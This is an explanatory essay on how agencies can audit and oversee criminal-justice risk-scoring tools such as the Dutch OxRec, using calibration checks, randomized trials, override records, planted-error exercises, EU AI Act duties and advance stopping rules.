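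Officials can distinguish a wrong score from effective supervision by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose a tool can give any whole percentage as a score, and an office supervises people intensively from 50%. If 48% of the people scored at 48% or 49% are reconvicted, but only 34% of those scored at 50% or 51%, the score is about right and the supervision probably explains the drop. The comparison needs treatment to change sharply at the cut-off, as it did in the mid-Atlantic city, where release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. It applies only near the cut-off, and fails if officials adjust their entries to push people over it. The invented office can't use it because its tool has only four scores.

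### When scrutiny creates the record

Suppose 200 people behave alike, and half of them commit an offence within two years, but a tool scores 100 of them at 20% and the other 100 at 40%. Those with the lower score see an official every three months, and 40% of the offenders among them are convicted again. Those with the higher score have weekly appointments and drug tests, and 80% of the offenders among them are convicted again.

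| Score | People | Actually offended | Convicted | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| 40% | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40% |

The calibration table would be perfect even though people with different scores behaved the same. Officials created the difference in recorded outcomes by acting on the scores.

Police searches raise a similar problem. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) models an analyst who knows whether people carried contraband only if the police searched them. If officers search one neighbourhood more often, its residents will have more finds on record even if they carry no more contraband. In child protection, social workers have more chances to substantiate a report about a family they visit often.

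The same police records later become inputs to risk scores. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a theoretical paper on predicting pretrial violence, examines groups that offend equally often but build up police records at different rates. Under its simplified assumptions, even the best possible tool makes less accurate "high-risk" judgments about the more heavily policed group. Recalibration doesn't remove this limit, because that group's records are less useful for distinguishing dangerous people from the rest.

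The effects of prevention and detection on the number of convictions can also cancel out. Suppose 80 of 100 people would offend without intensive supervision and half of them would be convicted, for a total of 40 convictions. With supervision, 50 offend and 80% of them are convicted, which is also 40. An office that compared convictions would conclude that supervision had no effect, although it had prevented 30 people from offending.

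*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that statistical analysis of routine records alone can't show whether two groups differ in their real outcomes or in how accurately those outcomes were recorded. The paper suggests comparing the recorded outcome with a related one, or examining some of the records much more closely. A child-protection agency could compare substantiated reports with hospital admissions for injury, which depend less on how often a social worker visits. A probation office could compare convictions for offences that victims reported with convictions that began with a drug test or an official's visit.

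Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust outcomes more when they don't depend on police resources, and give missed court dates and breaches of parole conditions as examples. Missed court dates are a good choice because the court records everyone's absences in the same way. Breaches of parole are more doubtful, since an official who sees someone weekly has more chances to find one.

Officials can easily test the records by looking for impossible entries. In the data of Angelova and colleagues, 1.4% of detained defendants had misconduct before trial on record, probably because of coding errors. That share is too small to affect the results, but 10% would have been a reason to stop and examine the database.

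### Showing the score in randomly chosen cases

An agency can also create the variation it needs by running a randomized trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in the trial of 1,891 bail hearings mentioned earlier. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly selected set of hearings. This tool scores the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signature, which requires no deposit.

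The judge's decisions agreed with the tool's recommendations in 75.5% of hearings where the judge saw the score and 69.9% of hearings where the judge did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% agreement for judges who saw the recommendations, which matches the rate in the hearings where this judge did not see them, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool.

A simplified version of the trial, in which the judge either releases or detains, shows what this design can reveal. A decision is an error if the judge releases someone who reoffends or detains someone who wouldn't have. Let a be the number of released people who reoffend, D the number detained, and R the unknown number of people who would reoffend if all were released. Then R − a of the detained would have reoffended, and

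errors = a + (D − (R − a)) = 2a + D − R

Random assignment makes R, the number of people who would reoffend if released, about the same in hearings with and without the score, so R cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's total errors from the other's. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings of each kind. Without the score, the judge detains 250 people, and 90 of those she releases reoffend. With it, she detains 260, and 80 of those she releases reoffend. The change in errors is 2 × (80 − 90) + (260 − 250) = −10, so she makes ten fewer errors with the score, although nobody knows the total in either group.

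A calibration check needs the R that disappears. The trial can therefore show whether giving judges the score improves their decisions, but not whether the predicted outcome occurs in 35% of cases scored at 35%. D'Amour explains that combining the two groups can narrow the range of possible results for a tool acting alone, because each group includes some outcomes that are missing from the other. This probably helped little in Dane County, where the judge released about three quarters of people on a signature whether or not she saw the score.

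Hiding the score is more useful for measuring how much its use changes outcomes. Suppose that, among people given a 55% risk of reconviction, 48% are reconvicted when officials don't see the score and 37% when they do. Showing the score then lowers the reconviction rate by 11 points. The remaining seven-point gap, between 48% and the predicted 55%, may mean that the score is too high, or that officials recognised some risky people from their files and supervised them anyway.

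All this assumes that the display affects people only through the official's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a judge would break this assumption by telling an arrestee about his score if that changed the arrestee's behaviour. In a comparison of supervision, "decision" has to include everything the official does differently, such as scheduling more frequent appointments. Officials may also detect more offences when they see people more often, so the 11 points could understate how many offences the supervision prevented.

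### Objections to randomising

Hiding a useful score could put people at risk, because a judge without it might release a violent man or detain a harmless one. But a human still decides every case with all the information she had before the agency bought the tool, and nobody knows whether the score is useful until someone tests it. In Dane County, showing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate, so there is no sign that people were worse off in hearings where it was hidden. Hiding a score is also very different from displaying a false one, which De-Arteaga and colleagues ruled out as unethical in child protection.

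That reply weakens as evidence accumulates, because continuing to randomise is hard to defend once interim results clearly show that the score prevents or causes harm. An agency should decide in advance who will review interim results and what result would end the trial.

Others object that chance shouldn't affect who goes to prison, but it already does wherever a rota assigns cases to judges who differ in leniency. This doesn't justify adding more chance, but a trial at least lets the agency learn from the variation. Consent is a harder problem, because defendants can't easily opt out of a court's procedures, and telling each of them whether the judge has seen a score could change their behaviour. The agency can still announce the trial publicly and explain its purpose.

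The practical difficulties may be greater than the ethical ones. Officials who see the score in half their cases may learn how the tool works and apply the same reasoning to the other half, which would make the effect look smaller. Randomising whole offices avoids this but requires many offices. The agency also needs about 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 48% and 37%. The invented office gives 100 people a year a score of 55%, so it would need more than six years to enrol both groups and two more to follow up the last people enrolled.

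Randomising release would supply the missing outcomes. A lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses, but a court that released prisoners to collect data would risk harm to victims who never agreed to it. The court could randomise only borderline cases in which judges disagree, although the existing differences between judges already provide much of the same information about those cases.

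Child-protection agencies have a milder option: they can send a social worker to a random sample of families whose reports they screened out. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes a way to choose which missing outcomes to collect on a limited budget, ranking them by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. But a visit intrudes on a family that hotline staff had decided to leave alone, and the social worker may record problems that would otherwise not have entered the files.

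## Who should run the checks, and when to stop using a tool

A probation officer who distrusts a score can change her advice about that one person, but she can't read the source code, ask the courts for 1,000 people's conviction records or switch the tool off. Each check must therefore go to someone with the access it requires. The last column of the table shows whether each check would have caught the swapped formulas in the Dutch OxRec software.

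| Check | Who does it | When | Would it have caught the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report scores that conflict with the file | Case official | Whenever one turns up | Unlikely |
| Estimate the risk before seeing the score | Case official | Every case | Perhaps, if someone compared groups |
| Recompute test cases from the published formula | Agency, but not the programmer | Before launch and after every software change | Yes, before the first real score |
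| Compare scores with outcomes, by group | Agency, with court data | Every year | Probably, from about 2021 |
| Inspect the code, the data and the agency's own checks | Outside body | Every few years | Yes, as happened in 2025 |

Officials need somewhere to send an odd score, and someone there has to recompute it, not just reply in writing. After Gijs van Dijck criticised OxRec's neighbourhood score in 2020, the probation service concluded that there was no discrimination and, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, took no steps over the next five years to measure whether there was any. The service would have found the swap if it had recomputed the score of one person who had never been detained.

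The agency has to recompute its test cases after every change because repairing one error can expose another. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and made a few other adjustments, which the letter does not list. It is therefore unclear whether the service also fixed the rule that counted anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, which only the swap had made harmless. The man in the earlier worked example should score 54.3% after three months in detention, and the original faulty software gave him 52.5%. With only the swap corrected, he would get 41.5% and drop from "high" to "medium". People with such short detentions made up as much as 46% of the records from 2011 and 2012, so correcting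 only the swap could have given wrong scores to a very large group whose scores had been nearly correct.

In its letter, the ministry also promises a programme to improve oversight of the tools, with an accountability document for each tool and a protocol for evaluating it. These will help if they name a person and a date for each check, since nobody was responsible for the tool before.

An outside body is useful because the agency has reasons not to look for defects. It chose the tool, trained its staff to trust it and defended it in public. But the Inspectorate of Justice and Security opened its first investigation into algorithms seven years after the service introduced OxRec, and no inspectorate can examine every tool each year. An inspectorate can, however, ask each agency for its latest test results and rerun a few of the cases itself. It also needs a legal right to see the code, and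 an agency that buys a tool has to secure that right in the contract.

Without this division of work, front-line staff can get the blame for a bad tool. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed the arrest on a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The same chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

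### What override records can reveal

Agencies that let officials depart from a score usually know how often they do so, but the overall rate can hide a fault that affects few people. Suppose officials in the invented office override 20% of scores, or 200 a year. Chance alone would move that total by up to about 25 in most years. If the software then loses the records of earlier convictions for 50 people, and officials override 60% of those scores instead of 20%, the total rises to 220. Nobody would notice, because that increase is within the usual variation.

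Managers can learn more from the reasons officials give for overriding a score. If officials have to choose a reason from a list, the number who choose "earlier convictions missing" would rise from almost none to 30 a year, and a manager could see the change within a few months. Records should also include the direction of each override and the software version, so that someone can compare the weeks before and after an update.

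Overrides can also rise for reasons unrelated to the software. A new manager may encourage staff to trust their own judgment, or a released man may commit a murder that makes everyone more cautious. Officials should recompute a sample of the scores, which takes an afternoon, to find out whether the software is calculating correctly.

A low rate is even harder to interpret. Officials may accept nearly every score because the scores are good, because they have stopped thinking about them, or because they and the tool rely on the same incomplete file. Dutch staff agreed with the tools for sexual offences more often than with OxRec. Yet nobody appears to have validated two of those tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, in the Netherlands, so the service has no evidence that they work for Dutch offenders.

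Green cites official guidance, including from the British data protection regulator, warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. It would be a mistake for an agency to respond by setting a minimum number of overrides. Officials would change scores to meet the quota, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made their decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. In Green's view, a tool that needs frequent overrides should be improved or dropped.

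Officials' own estimates are much more informative if they record them before the score appears. Dutch workers enter their final judgment right after seeing OxRec's score, so the records don't include what they thought beforehand. An extra field on the preceding screen would capture that. If filling it in took a minute per assessment, it would take 725 hours a year across the service, about half of one full-time job. Green also cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better after committing to a preliminary answer.

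These estimates can help explain a change in the scores. Suppose the office's average score rises from 22.5% to 30% in a month. If officials' first estimates also rise, from 21% to 28%, the caseload has probably become more difficult. If they stay at 21%, someone should check the software. In the Dutch case, officials' first estimates might have been lower than the scores for people who had not been detained and higher than the scores for people with long detentions. That pattern would have been a good reason to read the code.

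Comparing workers' own risk estimates with the tool's scores can't show which is right, because people have a poor sense of what a percentage should be. The workers' estimates also become less independent over time, since a worker who has seen 1,000 inflated scores may learn to inflate her own.

### Planting wrong scores in training

An agency that relies on officials to notice wrong scores can test whether they do by planting some. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. None of the studies of human review discussed earlier tested experienced officials with planted wrong risk scores, so the idea is plausible but unproven in this setting.

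Suppose 20 officials each assess 40 closed files, and in eight of those files the trainer has calculated the score without the person's earlier convictions. The officials then make 160 assessments of wrong scores and 640 of correct ones. If they flag the score in 96 of the 160 and 128 of the 640, they catch 60% of the faults and wrongly flag 20% of the correct scores.

Real faults would be rarer than in the exercise. If 50 of the office's 1,000 scores have this fault, officials who perform as well as they did in the exercise will flag 30 wrong scores and 190 correct ones, so only about one flag in seven will be right. Reviewing scores is still worthwhile if a tester can check each flagged score against the record in a few minutes.

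A uniform fault needs a different exercise. The trainer gives half of the officials correct scores and the other half doubled scores, then asks everyone whether the scores seem too high, too low or about right. If both halves answer alike, the agency can't rely on case review to catch this kind of miscalibration. With ten people in each half, the exercise could detect only a large difference between their answers.

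The results would be approximate. Officials who know an exercise contains planted errors will look harder than usual, though some may take closed files less seriously than live cases. The trainer also has to keep the altered files out of the live system.

The same exercise could settle a disagreement about whether officials should see how a score was produced. The Inspectorate wants probation workers to see which answers raised a person's score. But Green cites one study in which a transparent model made people worse at detecting its errors, and others in which explanations increased trust even in wrong advice. An agency could show the weights to half of the officials and compare how many of the planted faults each half finds.

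### What the EU AI Act would have required

The probation service told the Inspectorate that OxRec is not an AI system because it doesn't keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that the EU AI Act doesn't require this, and that OxRec qualifies because a statistical method derived its weights from data. The Inspectorate also considers OxRec high-risk, the category with the strictest rules short of a ban.

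The Act prohibits predicting crime solely by profiling people. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* concludes that OxRec, which at first resembles a banned system, falls outside the ban because a probation worker makes the final estimate and considers other information. On that reading, human review makes the tool lawful, although years of human review did not reveal its errors.

The Act gives some duties to the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and others to the deployer, which uses it. The Dutch service took its formula from Oxford but wrote its own software, so it could well be both. Four articles matter most here:

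| Article | Main duty | Would it have exposed the wrong scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and override it | Unlikely |
| 15, accuracy | The provider must achieve suitable accuracy, state it in the instructions and maintain it | Only if someone tested the installed software |
| 26, use | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep logs | Only if the instructions called for recomputing scores |
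| 72, monitoring after launch | The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Yes, if the data included outcomes by group |

Under Article 14, overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. But a worker who understood that bias still could not have known that the software had used the wrong formula. Under Article 15, the service could have reported the accuracy found in the Dutch validation, even though that validation had not tested the service's software.

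Article 26 comes closer by requiring deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and longer where the system's purpose calls for it. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could still recompute recent scores, but it could not compare a two-year prediction with its outcome. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which would help once somebody had found an error.

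According to the Inspectorate, the service has until 2 August 2030 to meet most of the requirements because OxRec was already in use. That date matches the special deadline for public authorities in the Act as adopted in 2024. The EU has since postponed the general starting dates for high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as OxRec's and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't in itself move the separate 2030 deadline, but the Inspectorate wrote before the amendment, so the service should confirm the date in the amended text. Under the 2024 text, a major redesign after the duties begin could bring an older system under the rules sooner.

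None of this is a reason to delay the checks. The Act also doesn't cover every tool that needs them. According to the Inspectorate, the Act excludes the three tools for sexual offences because people devised their scoring rules, but a programmer can mistype a points table as easily as a weight.

### Green's proposal to test the tool and its reviewers first

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must first write a report. The agency has to explain why an algorithm belongs in this decision, show that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, and open its code and data to inspection. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If people are supposed to oversee the tool, the agency also needs evidence that they can. None of the policies Green surveyed requires agencies to test this.

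He suggests running experiments with lay people first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the tool. The agency would adopt the tool only if the results suggest that it improves decisions, and would keep monitoring it. The report would then go to the public or an elected body for approval. His model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's consent to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the procedure for new regulations, in which the public can comment on a draft and the agency has to respond.

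Green's proposal might still have allowed the use of OxRec in 2018, because the errors were in the service's own program and not in the published formula. An experiment with a correct demonstration version might have shown that the tool helped workers make better predictions. Green's demand for open source code would have let outsiders find the errors, but only if someone compared the code with the formula. The proposal should therefore also require the agency to test the installed software and publish the test cases with the results.

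A small probation office can't afford to run two rounds of experiments for a tool it uses 1,000 times a year. Agencies with the same tool could share a study, though Green notes that officials' responses depend on local details. A reasonable compromise would be one shared experiment and a short local exercise with planted errors. Full public approval could be limited to tools that affect liberty or family life, and Green restricts his proposal to high-stakes uses.

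A more serious objection is that officials still have to make decisions while the agency gathers evidence, and unaided judgment may be worse than an imperfect tool. Green's case against human oversight relies partly on studies in which people predict less accurately than algorithms. He doesn't want to abandon algorithms altogether, but he makes human judgment the default when evidence is lacking. This puts the burden of proof only on the algorithm, since nobody asks a probation service to validate its workers' intuition before they advise a court.

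The remedy is to test both the tool and unaided judgment. The Dutch service has workers' final judgments going back years, and since February 2026 it has been collecting judgments made without OxRec. By 2028 it could begin to compare these newer judgments with actual reoffending. That would be better evidence about unaided judgment than a podcast's remark about tossing a coin, though it wouldn't be a clean experiment, because the caseload may have changed in the meantime and the faulty scores influenced the earlier judgments.

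### How the Dutch service stopped using OxRec

In July 2025, the Inspectorate told the boards of the three probation organisations about its first findings and warned them about the risks of using OxRec. It later advised them to repair the software as soon as possible, and to suspend the tool if they couldn't repair it quickly. The service objected that suspension would seriously harm its operations, but the Inspectorate had not examined that claim.

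The service corrected the swap that autumn and kept using the tool. The Inspectorate delivered its final report in December. On 5 February 2026, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note for the state secretary, set out a plan to stop using OxRec on 12 February, the day the report became public. The prosecution service, the courts and the prison service had been consulted.

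The boards had known of the errors for about seven months. At the usual rate, staff would have produced some 25,000 scores in that time. When parliament asked why the tool had not been stopped sooner, the state secretary answered that the change affected many workers and that new working arrangements took time to prepare. According to Struijs and Van Bruggen, an earlier pause was not considered responsible.

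This is partly true. During the pause, workers make their usual structured assessment, and a second reader or a discussion with colleagues replaces the comparison with OxRec. If a colleague spent half an hour on each of 43,500 assessments, the service would need 14 or 15 more full-time staff. But the service already had most of its fallback, because workers had always completed the structured assessment before OxRec appeared on their screens.

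Short of a full stop, it could also have kept the score out of reports to judges, or calculated the score with a correct spreadsheet until the software was ready. The ministry's letter, its internal note and the answers to parliament mention neither option, nor any warning to courts in the months before the pause. The pause began on publication day, which suggests that publicity influenced the timing at least as much as the preparations did.

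The service intends to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements, and the ministry promises that the software will be fully verified first. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reports that the Inspectorate will check progress every six months. The state secretary expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. In early October there was no sign of that update or of a restart, but the tool's exact status is uncertain.

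### A stopping rule written in advance

In July 2025 the boards had to decide whether the errors were serious enough to stop using the tool, who could stop it, and what staff would do instead, while tens of thousands of reports a year depended on it. An agency can make most of these decisions before it launches a tool.

The agency needs different thresholds for different kinds of evidence. A confirmed software error should be enough reason to stop displaying scores if it can move someone into another risk category. The agency doesn't need to wait for outcomes, because it already knows that the software isn't working as it should. For a gap between scores and outcomes, it could stop when the whole 95% range of the observed-to-expected ratio lies below 0.8 or above 1.2. Under that rule, the invented office with inflated scores, whose range was 0.51 to 0.70, would have to stop using the tool,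 while the small agency, whose range was 0.45 to 1.11, would keep using it and collect more data.

These limits are a matter of judgment, and a faulty score may still be better than none. If the agency knows why the scores are off, recalibrating them may be enough, but a warning alone is a poor substitute. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing if it came with a list of concerns about its reliability. Green objects that the court gave judges contradictory guidance by both praising the tool's accuracy and warning of its errors.

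A lack of evidence that a tool's scores are accurate should also count as a reason to stop using it. The ministry saw no need to pause the three tools for sexual offences, since the Inspectorate had found no errors in their individual scores. But an agency that stops using a tool only when someone finds a fault has an incentive not to look for one. Permission to use a tool could expire after, say, four years unless the agency has compared the tool's scores with local outcomes. Staff used Static-99R about 1,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, so the Dutch service is accumulating the records it would need for that comparison.

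One named person should have the power to stop the tool, and it shouldn't be the manager responsible for promoting its use. Once the tool crosses a threshold, stopping should be the default. A director who wants to continue, perhaps because they think stopping would do more harm, would have to give signed, written reasons within a few days and send them to the courts that receive the scores.

The fallback has to work on the day the tool stops. Staff could practise it by assessing cases without the score for one day every few months, which would also show how long it takes and whether newer staff can do it. Having a second person read a case doesn't show how often similar people reoffend, so the procedure should include a table of recent official reoffending rates for people leaving prison, people under supervision and other main groups.

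The agency must also decide what to do about people it has already scored. Even if nobody can reconstruct what a worker would have advised with a correct score, a worker can still judge whether the person needs new advice now. The agency could recompute the old scores automatically, select people whose category changes and who are still in detention or under supervision, and have a worker review their files. British family doctors and the US Bureau of Prisons did comparable work after the errors in QRISK2 and PATTERN, respectively.

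Before a restart, the agency has to repeat both the software tests and the comparison with outcomes. The Dutch service can do this without waiting another two years if it still has the answers that workers entered from 2018 onwards. It can run them through the repaired software and compare the results with reoffending that the courts have already recorded. If the service removes the neighbourhood score and income because they may discriminate indirectly, it will have to estimate the remaining weights again. The earlier Dutch validation would then no longer describe the formula in use, so the service would need a new comparison in any case.
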